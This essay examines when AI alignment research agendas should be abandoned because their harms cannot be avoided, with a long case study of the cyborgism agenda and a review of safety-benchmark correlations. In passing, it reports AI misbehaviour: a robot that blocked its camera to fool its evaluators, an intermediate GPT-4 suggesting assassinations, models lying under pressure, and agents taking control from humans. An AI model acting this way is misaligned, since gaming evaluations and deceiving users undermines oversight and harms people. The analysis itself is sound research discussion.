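# When an alignment agenda should be dropped because its harms cannot be avoided

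## How research meant to make AI safe can do harm

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build or use them intend. An alignment agenda is a research programme in which people identify a way that systems go wrong, propose a technique or theory to fix it, and explain how the fix would work. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers work backwards from a trained neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to the algorithms it has learned, partly in the hope of catching a system that deceives its operators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Other researchers deliberately build misaligned models, called "model organisms", to study how misalignment arises. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) counts all of these as alignment efforts,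 along with the money and institutional backing behind them.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and so shortens the time left to make them safe. Guest and colleagues call a system more capable if it does better on some set of tasks, or does equally well on average over a wider set. Much alignment work also makes systems more capable in this sense, because a system that does what its developer wants is more useful. RLHF has made models better at summarising text as well as more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposal for "AI safety via debate" described how the technique could improve accuracy at classifying images. Sorting projects by their researchers' aims works well enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show what side effects a project will have.

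A method or result is dual use if it can serve both safety work and work that increases danger. A capabilities externality is the advance in general AI capability that a safety project causes as a side effect. The externality depends on what people actually do with a finding, so a dual-use finding that never leaves a small safety team may have almost none.

### Differential progress

If safety and danger both advance, it matters which gets ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in a 2002 paper on the ways humanity might go extinct. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage and comments on it line by line. Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, bans probably won't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but people can still affect how fast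 technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others, such as developing vaccines and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. A 2019 restatement put more weight on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future.

In AI, differential progress means speeding up safety work more than the work that creates the danger. If a project brings a needed safety technique forward by two years and dangerous systems forward by one, the world is a year better prepared. But if it brings the technique forward by two months and the systems by three, the world is worse off, even if the technique is very good.

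In practice nobody has numbers like these, and even the direction of the effect can be hard to predict. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which can give a country more reason to strike first because it has less to fear from retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included superintelligence, on the grounds that it would help humanity cope with nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now. He suggests regular re-evaluation by independent judges, which is sensible but gives little guidance to a funder who has to decide this year.

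### Routes to harm

Safety research can do harm most directly when it leads to a discovery that makes AI systems more capable. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on increasing context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in which Poli and others wrote that the work would not have been possible without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. This is only one example, and Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental advances matter much overall, because so many people are already trying to build more capable systems deliberately. Their argument seems right about typical findings but is less reassuring about the rare one that opens a new line of work.

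Commerce is probably the more important channel, because a chatbot that insults its users is hard to sell. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) that RLHF played a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT by making it polite enough for users, governments and the press, and that ChatGPT's success then helped set off a race for more powerful systems. Revenue from one generation of systems pays for the next, and competitors join in. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. Warnings about AI can also attract people to build it, because an argument that AI could be catastrophic is usually also an argument that it could be very powerful. Guest and colleagues observe that the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all acted, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale AI risks.

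Commercial incentives also produce what Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley, a range of safety levels at which releasing a system is worthwhile for the developer but not for society. In an invented example, a developer would gain $1 billion from releasing a system and lose $10 billion, everything it has, if the release ended in catastrophe. It will release the system once the chance of catastrophe falls below 10%. Society as a whole would gain $5 billion from the release and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.5%. If alignment researchers reduce the risk from 20% to 5%, the developer will release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, at an expected loss to society of $50 billion against a gain of $5 billion. If they go on to reduce the risk below 0.5%, release becomes worthwhile for society too.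 The same line of research can therefore be harmful or beneficial depending on where it stops, even when the developer judges the risk correctly.

Developers will often misjudge how safe a system is, and partial safety can be the reason. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects but instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so its evaluators thought it had succeeded. A technique may also work on current systems and fail on stronger ones, while its success leads people to think the problem is under control. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which misbehaved in public in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have prevented the worst of this with RLHF. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not, since the episode spread awareness of alignment problems and caused little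 damage. This is speculation about public opinion, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the same reasoning would count against almost any successful repair.

Publishing an alignment technique can also do harm, because the technique steers a system towards whatever target the trainer chooses, and the trainer need not be the person who invented it. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 with RLHF to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester who used the intermediate version reported that it tried to satisfy any request, and that it suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name, when the tester posed as an anti-AI radical. Another developer using the same published method could stop training at that point. The developer may also be the one who intends harm, as when a totalitarian government uses well-aligned systems for mass surveillance. Guest and colleagues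 call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is the party the system acts for.

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to be harmful on balance, because it makes AI systems easier for malicious actors to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, is sceptical of such a general conclusion. The account by Guest and colleagues already contains one reason for scepticism. When the would-be misuser is a customer and the developer is not malicious, aligning the system more closely with the developer makes misuse harder. Yum's argument is strongest where malicious actors can train their own systems or obtain someone else's weights.

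An experiment can also do harm before anyone publishes or sells anything. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout caused many deaths (the number is disputed) and seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. Alignment experiments that create a hazard in order to study it, such as model organisms of misalignment, raise a similar worry. A weak misaligned model on an isolated machine is far less dangerous than a thermonuclear bomb. But Guest and colleagues note that sufficiently capable models might be dangerous even during training or limited deployment, and an experimenter's precautions can fail if they rest on a wrong assumption, as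 the bomb designers' calculations did.

### The viability standard

None of this shows that alignment research is a bad idea in general, and Guest and colleagues regard it as extremely valuable. What the routes do supply is a set of charges that a critic could bring against a particular agenda. The viability standard is the rule that an agenda may go on only if there is a convincing plan for avoiding its serious harms. It rests on a short argument:

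1. The agenda would cause serious harm.
2. The harm is unavoidable: no available change to the agenda would prevent it without also removing most of the benefit.
3. Nobody should pursue an agenda with serious unavoidable harm.

Therefore, researchers should drop the agenda.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the agenda has to reject a premise. Premises (1) and (2) are claims about the agenda in question and need evidence about it. A defender can attack (1) by arguing that the harm is minor, or that it would happen anyway, in which case the agenda does not cause it. To attack (2), the defender needs a way to avoid the harm. Guest and colleagues are confident that people can sufficiently mitigate the problems they describe, and they list many measures, including outside audits, licences for risky systems, and keeping a model on the developer's own servers so that the developer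 can withdraw it. Researchers can withhold a finding themselves, but a plan that relies on licensing needs other people to set up the licensing regime.

The argument usually comes with a rule of proof that a harm counts as unavoidable unless there is a convincing plan for avoiding it. Without this rule, critics would have to establish premise (2) by showing that no such plan exists anywhere, which is nearly impossible. The rule instead requires a plan from the people who propose the agenda, who presumably know it best. However, it will condemn some agendas whose harms somebody could have avoided with more thought. The rule also covers only premise (2). Critics still have to give reasons for expecting a serious harm, or anyone could halt a project by imagining a catastrophe and demanding a plan against it. How good a plan must be to count as convincing is a separate question.

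Premise (3) is a strict moral principle. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, presents a more sweeping argument. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so giving it to her means she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. In the AI version, a serious safety failure is certain to happen eventually, and the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If we should not do what we expect to make things worse, it follows that we should not provide AI safety.

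Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and each reply they consider involves giving something up. Perhaps safety can improve faster than danger grows, so that the failure never comes. Perhaps people can limit the damage when it does. Or perhaps a worse first failure is acceptable because of what humanity learns from it or gains in the meantime. The puzzle depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain, so a reader who doubts that has little reason to worry about the rest.

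The moral premise at the end is the part that matters for the viability standard. Cappelen and colleagues forbid only what makes things worse on the whole, so an agenda that did some harm and more good would pass. Premise (3) doesn't weigh harm against benefit. Under it, serious unavoidable harm is enough to end an agenda, whatever the expected benefit. The benefit matters only in deciding whether a harm is "unavoidable", because a change that would gut the agenda does not count as a way to avoid the harm.

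As Nielsen recounts, many biologists who had been pursuing some basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity published a joint warning in *Science* about its dangers and publicly abandoned the work. Mirror bacteria would be ordinary bacteria rebuilt from mirror-image molecules. Some researchers believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, which could lead to mass extinctions.

### What "viable" does not mean

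"Viable" is a misleading word here because it usually describes a project that would work, and an agenda can be technically feasible and still fail the standard. One example is the plan to train language models into autonomous alignment researchers. *Cyborgism*, which proposes that people steer language models by hand instead, argues that a good automated researcher would need more stable goals, longer coherence, a better grasp of reality and more robustness. It says models still lack these same properties to become autonomous agents that could take control away from humans. If this is correct, succeeding at the agenda causes the harm, because developers cannot remove the dangerous properties without losing the abilities that make the model a good researcher.

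Viability also doesn't settle which projects to fund first. Guest and colleagues advise public-interest funders to give low priority to making chatbots follow ordinary instructions more accurately, because companies have every reason to do this work themselves and a grant may only replace what they would have spent. The grant's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is therefore small for both benefits and harms. If companies would have made the same improvement in the same month, the grant has hardly hastened anything, so the agenda can meet the viability standard and still be a poor use of money.

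An agenda may be viable even if its results should not be published openly. Imagine an interpretability team whose results would help safety researchers detect deception but would also show any competent engineer how to design a more capable network. Open publication might be wrong, but the agenda may still be viable if the team shares its results only with people who are building safeguards. Guest and colleagues suggest considering this arrangement for dual-use findings, though they add that it will often be inappropriate because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes the work harder for outsiders to check. Since this team relies on secrecy to avoid the harm, its agenda is viable only as long as the results stay secret.

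## The cyborgism agenda and its commitment to stop

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus published *Cyborgism*, a plan for using language models to speed up alignment research. They described how the plan could backfire, proposed keeping some of its tools secret, and accepted that they might have to abandon the work. The proposal is a useful test of the viability standard because Kees and Janus tried to answer the charge of harm before critics pressed it.

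OpenAI had recently published an alignment plan in which language models would do more and more of the research while people mostly supervised. Kees and Janus thought this approach was dangerous. They expected that, unless humanity coordinated to prevent it, a powerful autonomous agent would eventually take control of the long-term future away from people, perhaps by causing human extinction. They used "autonomous agent" to mean an AI system that behaves as if it has goals and deliberately chooses actions to achieve them, with little human help. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before such an agent took control, without making that happen sooner.

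### Steering a base model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers usually train it further, for example with RLHF, so that it answers questions like a helpful assistant. Without that further training, it continues whatever document it receives, such as a physicist's notebook or an angry comment thread, in the way that such documents tend to go. Janus introduced the term "simulator" for this kind of system in 2022, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide to the agenda that Kees wrote with two pseudonymous co-authors.

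Kees and Janus thought that further training narrows what a model can do and gradually makes it more goal-directed. They preferred to leave base models as they were and have a person supply the goals. Their "cyborg" is a person working with a base model through software that gives the person close control over what the model writes.

Their main example of such software was Loom, which Janus built for GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. The user writes an opening and Loom gets several continuations from the model. The user picks one, edits it if necessary and asks for more. Loom keeps every continuation in a branching tree so that the user can go back and try another. In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, Janus describes generating from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations before choosing one, then branching again, usually within a paragraph. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000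 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. Janus typed little of this text and mostly steered the model by choosing among continuations.

Some weaknesses of base models become useful under this arrangement. A researcher who generates twenty continuations needs only one good one, whereas a company that sells a chatbot needs even the worst answers to be acceptable. Because a model has no context beyond the text it is given, it can also approach a problem afresh, which people find hard to do. Kees and Janus proposed to build more tools like Loom and to train alignment researchers to use them.

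The evidence that any of this helped was thin. Janus reported that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much directly with alignment research. It had helped indirectly, because hours of daily use had taught Janus how such models behave. Janus's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Janus wrote about this in 2020, about two years before it was widely known. The example is impressive but awkward for the agenda. Chain-of-thought prompting makes models better at a great many tasks, so one of the clearest discoveries to come out of this way of working was dual use.

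### The missing pieces

Kees and Janus used "missing pieces" to mean the four properties that a good automated researcher would share with a dangerous agent. The base models of the time were not goal-directed, because predicting text gives a model no outcome to aim for, and a small change in the prompt can lead to quite different text. They became incoherent over long documents, partly because each mistake in a text is evidence that its author makes mistakes, so a good predictor will produce more of them. They had little information about the present and could not reliably give the date unless somebody typed it in. They were also erratic, because every odd sentence took the text further from the training data. Anyone who wants to delegate research to such a model will see these as four faults to repair, and repairing them is capabilities research.

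The timing makes this worse. A model can replace a human researcher only in very narrow tasks until developers supply the missing pieces, and once they do, a dangerous agent is probably close. People who rely on delegation will therefore have a useful and reasonably safe assistant for only a short time, if at all.

One alternative to building an agent is to build something more modest, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions or a "genie" that carries out one order and waits for the next. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus argue that these need nearly the same components as an agent. A good oracle has to try to answer correctly. A base model does not do this, since the most likely continuation of a question is often not the best answer. An oracle also has to break a hard question into parts, keep track of them and know about the current state of the world. Even if the finished oracle were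 perfectly safe, a critic could still object to the research needed to build it, because that research would bring agents closer.

The argument is more convincing about the overlap in skills than about the danger. A system that can stay on task for a week would not necessarily seize power, and someone who thinks developers can align or contain capable agents has little reason to avoid building them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes AI control, a line of work in which researchers assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and try to get useful work out of them anyway by monitoring them and preventing sabotage. If control works, the useful period could last much longer than Kees and Janus expected.

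### Three ways to fail

The first failure mode in *Cyborgism* is that the agenda doesn't speed up alignment research. Kees and Janus admitted that much of their evidence was anecdotal. They thought that doing existing kinds of work somewhat faster would achieve only so much, so they mainly hoped that people working closely with simulators would think in ways that had not been possible before. They also worried that they could spend years on tools nobody needed if they didn't stay in close touch with users. None of this is a harm under the viability standard, but without benefits the agenda would have nothing to offset its side effects.

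Another possibility is that the research improves capabilities directly. Kees and Janus pointed out that usefulness and agency differ in principle. Making Wikipedia more accurate, for example, makes it more useful without making it more of an agent. However, they found it hard to imagine a research tool that was very capable without being an agent, and they compared the problem to improving a missile. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by changing its shape or aiming it more finely, but nobody can predict the wind exactly. To do much better, the engineer has to install a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight, which makes the missile far more useful because it does some of the aiming itself. Kees and Janus expected research tools to develop in the same way, with each attractive new feature taking over another decision from the user. They also warned against relying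 on technicalities, since a system that behaves like an agent may well be one, even if its makers used no reinforcement learning and it waits for approval before acting.

Such tools create another temptation to train models on the data they produce. When people steer a model, they leave a record of how a person supplies direction. Training a model on that record would save effort, but it would also help to replace the person whom the tool keeps in charge. For example, a Loom user who keeps one continuation and discards nine has made the kind of comparison that developers use in RLHF, although Kees and Janus don't make this point.

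Some of the agenda's own longer-term ideas move in this direction. Kees and Janus suggested fine-tuning models on data from cyborg sessions, possibly with a separate model for each user, and noted that this could slide into ordinary capabilities research if done carelessly. Janus also wanted custom models trained on personal data and human feedback. As protection, the two proposed choosing directions where the trade-off between usefulness and agency was obvious and staying constantly vigilant. This attitude is reasonable but not much of a plan, since they had just explained how natural each small step would feel.

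The remaining failure mode is that if Loom or a successor helped alignment researchers think better, capabilities researchers could use it too. Kees and Janus called this the weakest link in their account of the risks, and it worried them most. They did see some hope for alignment. They described capabilities research as largely trial and error with quick feedback, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical, so a tool for exploring ideas in prose might help alignment more. But they also noted that if capabilities researchers make rapid progress without understanding much about intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal. They concluded that people should expect any new tool to be dual use.

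If a team fails to speed up alignment because its tools are useless, capabilities researchers gain nothing by copying them. But the team could still make a dangerous discovery, such as a way to make models more agentic.

### The barriers and what they cost

Kees and Janus proposed what they called soft barriers to limit the spread of tools. Developers could avoid public demonstrations and avoid releasing anything that worked out of the box. If this wasn't enough, they would keep significant parts of the work closed-source and carefully restrict who could use new tools. Kees and Janus admitted that the barriers would probably work less well the more the methods sped up research.

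They didn't explain why, but there are two obvious reasons. First, a tool that doubles its users' output gives others much more reason to reverse-engineer it, or to hire somebody who has used it, than a tool that saves an hour a week. Second, the barriers also burden the alignment researchers the tool is meant for. Software that is awkward to set up will put off many of them, and they generally have less engineering help than a large AI company.

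This is a serious problem under the viability standard. If good tools can't be kept secret and only poor tools are harmless, the harm may be unavoidable. It might be avoidable if most of the benefit would come from a few dozen people who could use the tools under strict conditions. Kees and Janus didn't estimate how many users the agenda needed, so it's difficult to say whether the harm could be avoided.

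The comments under *Cyborgism* suggest how the barriers worked in practice. A reader who had tried Loom found it frustrating and asked for a video of an experienced user at work. The reader received a video and a playlist, and was told that the open-source version was old and difficult to use, that newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible, and that anyone interested could ask privately. Other readers could not find a public copy of Bonsai, a version of Loom hosted by Conjecture, an AI safety company whose staff had helped develop the ideas. Outsiders could therefore watch a demonstration and use an old version, but could not use the best software. This protected the code more than the method, which a competent programmer could reproduce from the description of Loom. One commenter had already done something similar with git, a standard program for tracking versions of files.

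### The commitment to abandon the work

Kees and Janus had a last resort if the barriers were not enough. They wrote that if they ever felt the risks were too great, they would have to be ready to give up a line of work or even "shut down the project entirely". They did not set a threshold, say how they would measure the risks, or name who would make the decision.

A commitment of this kind is hard to apply even in good faith. If a large AI company started using Loom, Kees and Janus might regard this as the disaster they had feared or as a minor leak from a project that was still worthwhile, and both readings would be consistent with what they wrote. They also had no way to estimate how much the tools sped up alignment or capabilities research, so they could not have known which was gaining more.

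"Cyborgism" acknowledged a significant risk of building systems in which the human was not really the source of agency. It listed a formal account of agency as future work, so that safety would not depend entirely on the good judgment of cyborgism researchers. Until somebody produced that account, safety depended on those researchers to judge whether a tool had become too much of an agent, even though they had built the tool and hoped it would work.

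It is also unclear who "we" refers to. Kees and Janus invited interested readers to join them on a Discord server, and by May 2023, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, researchers in AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for the field, were working on the agenda. Kees and Janus could stop their own work but not everyone else's. They mentioned the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to be done when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it alone, but their commitment does not address it.

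Stopping also works better against some harms than others. A team can cancel a fine-tuning experiment that has started to produce an agent, and that may well be enough if the team has released nothing. But it cannot take back a published tool or an idea that other people have understood. By the time capabilities researchers have visibly adopted a method, its inventors can prevent little by abandoning it. To prevent the harm that worried them most, Kees and Janus would have had to act on a forecast before they published anything. A commitment to stop when the risks feel too great makes it easy to wait for evidence that arrives too late.

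In the authors' defence, this was an early proposal from a small group, and any exact threshold they named in February 2023 would have been largely invented. Saying publicly that the project might have to end also has some value, because it makes it easier for a colleague to raise the question later. The statement shows that they were willing to stop, but it doesn't give them much help in deciding when.

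### Objections from readers

In the comments, one reader raised what they considered the most fundamental objection, that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. The case for the agenda depends on this, because a cyborg is supposed to differ from an agent in that only the human steers. The reply conceded that the question was critical and described keeping the human fully in control as the whole point. Another commenter, who was enthusiastic about the agenda, argued that it was false to say without qualification that only the human steers. The model's continuations push the text in some directions and not others, so a person who chooses among ten of them is still limited to options the model wrote. A third suggested that if things went wrong, the person and the machine together might develop goals that neither had to begin with, and that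 the failure would probably not look like a struggle between them.

Users' experiences suggest that the worry is practical as well as philosophical. One commenter described losing the sense of a barrier between their thoughts and the generated text, and warned others about lost sleep and about models that continue a negative train of thought. Janus recognised the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but thought that seeing many continuations at once made each one less affecting, and that only psychologically resilient people should work this way. The three failure modes do not include harm to the user, which also matters for the commitment to stop, because someone immersed in a tool for hours a day may be badly placed to judge whether it has become dangerous.

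Other readers doubted that the gains would be large, because people are slow. They cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a model takes over a share *p* of the work and does it instantly, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). Delegating half the work makes the researcher at most twice as fast, and delegating nine tenths at most ten times as fast. In cyborgism the person has to read the continuations and choose between them, so a substantial share of the work is bound to stay with them. One sceptic said they would be very surprised if the method improved research rates by even 50%, and expected agents to do better. A defender agreed that full agents would eventually do better, but thought people should stay involved for as long as they could.

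This limit on the benefits also limits the harm. Another commenter observed that a misaligned cyborg with no agentic AI in it cannot improve itself rapidly, because it has to wait for the human. Capabilities researchers who adopted the tools would be slowed in the same way. So if the sceptics were right about human speed, the tools were less dangerous than Kees and Janus feared, and the agenda was less worth pursuing.

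### What happened to the agenda

Interest in cyborgism was greatest in 2023. The *Cyborgism* sequence on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, contains five further posts on related ideas. In November 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a survey of the field, estimated that about six people were working on cyborgism full-time, with a question mark after the number. It also credited the agenda with "an active attitude towards risk assessment". The next annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, gave only a question mark for the number of full-time workers and listed one output for the year.

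That output was a program called Pantheon, which Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released in July 2024 and described in *Pantheon Interface*. The user types their thoughts one at a time, and AI characters respond with questions and comments meant to prompt further thinking. Kees and Vanhanen had intended to rely much more on base models, but their base-model characters began producing nonsense when given a user's ordinary writing. A chat model therefore writes the characters' responses, and a base model only predicts what the user will write next. As a result, the agenda's most visible tool depends mainly on the kind of further-trained model that *Cyborgism* had advised researchers to avoid.

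Pantheon was public, ready to use and open source, so it also had none of the proposed barriers. Kees and Vanhanen wrote that they had considered the possible harms of open-sourcing it and expected them to be "fairly minimal", but they didn't give their reasons. They were probably right, since it's hard to see how a program for thinking aloud would bring powerful AI much closer. But this was an easy case, because neither the tool's benefits nor its dangers seemed very large, so they did not have to choose between them. In the comments, one of the makers said they mostly expected to move on to other projects.

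Parts of the work continued under other names. Vanhanen later co-founded a company, Mosaic Labs, and still works on new interfaces for language models. Arb Research lists Janus among the people studying model psychopathology (strange behaviour in language models) and mentions cyborgism as a related topic under the training of a model's character. Anthropic also cites Janus's earlier account of simulators on its Alignment Science Blog, in a discussion of predictive models and the characters they take on.

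Meanwhile, AI companies built agents, which were in wide use by 2026. According to Arb Research, by 2025 most of the industry was funding attempts to use existing models to align later ones. It also reported that the leaders of three large AI companies had given dates for fully automating AI research and development, the earliest being mid-2027. Kees and Janus had hoped to offer an alternative to this approach, but the companies supplied many of the missing pieces without help from cyborgism.

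There appears to be no public report of anyone applying the commitment, either to a single direction or to the whole project. The closest example is the brief check before Pantheon's release. Kees and Janus may still have kept their word, because the tools may never have become powerful enough to make the risks seem too great. They could also have dropped a dangerous idea without announcing it, to avoid drawing attention to it. But without a stated threshold or a record of decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the project was deliberately stopped or its members moved on to other things.

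## How much a safety project advances capabilities

The argument for dropping an agenda assumes that the agenda would cause serious harm. Nobody could say how much harm cyborgism would cause, because nobody had measured how much Loom sped up research. Measurement is easier when a project produces a technique for training or modifying a model, because researchers can compare the model's general abilities and safety with and without the technique.

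### The relative-improvement test

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety researchers should show that they improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. The researcher first measures how much a method improves a safety metric, then checks whether it also improves a measure that tends to rise with general capabilities, such as a model's accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or an agent's score in Atari games. The method passes if it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. Under a stricter version for more cautious researchers, general capabilities should hardly change.

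One example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike a model's training data. Image models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at it, so a team could report progress on anomaly detection just by training a better image model. That would not make the model safer than it would have been by default. Other methods pass the test of improving safety without advancing capabilities, because they improve detection while accuracy stays about the same.

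A method that improves safety a lot and capabilities a little passes the looser version of the test, but it still brings powerful systems closer, so a critic can still argue for premise (1). Passing the strict version removes the most direct reason to believe that premise. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, but there is no sensible way to divide ten points on an honesty test by two points of ImageNet accuracy. In practice, researchers applying their test have to report both the safety and the capabilities results, which is useful even if nobody can combine them.

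Some goals that sound like safety also involve a good deal of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs, a calibrated one is as confident as its record justifies, and an honest one asserts what it believes. Suppose a model says that Toronto is the capital of Canada because it has wrongly learned this. The model is honest but not truthful, and teaching it that the capital is Ottawa would make it more truthful only by adding to its general knowledge. If the model instead knows the capital is Ottawa but says Toronto because the user seems to want that answer, it needs to become more honest, which requires no new knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to other researchers.

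Later evidence supports the distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large dataset that measures what a model believes separately from what it says. Larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Simple interventions on models' internal representations made them more honest. So honesty does not seem to come automatically with scale, and researchers can work on it separately. A team that used such an intervention would still have to check the model's general abilities afterwards to pass the strict test.

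Human preferences raise the same difficulty as truthfulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to give answers that users like will tend to make it more capable. They suggested that researchers model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, rather than preferences about how to do a task. They also considered the objection that researchers must sometimes advance capabilities to study later safety problems. They replied that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. Waiting is less attractive to anyone who thinks too little time will remain for safety work once those capabilities exist.

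### The capabilities score

To report progress relative to capabilities, safety researchers need safety metrics that do not simply rise with capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the field's benchmarks met this requirement. It used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances, which is easy to do, even by accident, if any more capable model gets a better safety score.

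They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capabilities benchmarks, which covered mathematics, common sense, medical questions and other subjects. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a benchmark would not dominate just because its scores were more spread out. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the capabilities score of the model is

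*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Among the examples Ren and colleagues list, it ranges from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

For each safety benchmark they arranged the scores so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order and zero if the orders are unrelated, and it is negative if the more capable models tend to rank as less safe. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The results for chat models varied widely:

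| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
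| Supervising strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Supervising strong models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resisting altered or tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Using training compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model, as the measure gave similar results for most of these benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capabilities.

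Calibration metrics differ widely in how closely they track accuracy. In language models, the Brier score, a common metric, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The two differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and have zero calibration error. The second term is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of being wrong, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model gets a much better Brier score only because it is more accurate. A researcher comparing calibration methods on a single model might reasonably use the Brier score, but someone comparing different models would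 mostly be measuring accuracy.

The negative correlations show that some safety measures worsened as capability rose. More capable models knew more about weapons and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues therefore deny that rising capability makes AI safer overall, even though it raises many safety scores. They also say that a low correlation is no evidence that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless benchmark could have one too.

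Some of Ren and colleagues' conclusions go further than their data. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, so it is unsurprising that more capable models do better on it. Its makers wanted questions hard enough to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The 77.7% correlation between GPQA scores and general capabilities does not show whether a particular method of supervision makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research. They showed that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks will track capabilities, which is a much narrower finding.

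### Later measurements

The models in that study are now old, and newer work makes some of the individual correlations look less reliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models differently. BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, is meant to measure bias, but accuracy on it correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already found a 76.8% correlation between capabilities and scores on the version of BBQ in which the text supplies the answer. Even so, according to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

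*Safetywashing* suggested that researchers look for metrics with little connection to capabilities. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused its data for nine such benchmarks and found that many also had very low correlations with one another, with the exception of the three jailbreak tests. A team that improves one of these scores may have made real progress on one property, but it can't assume that the model is safer in general.

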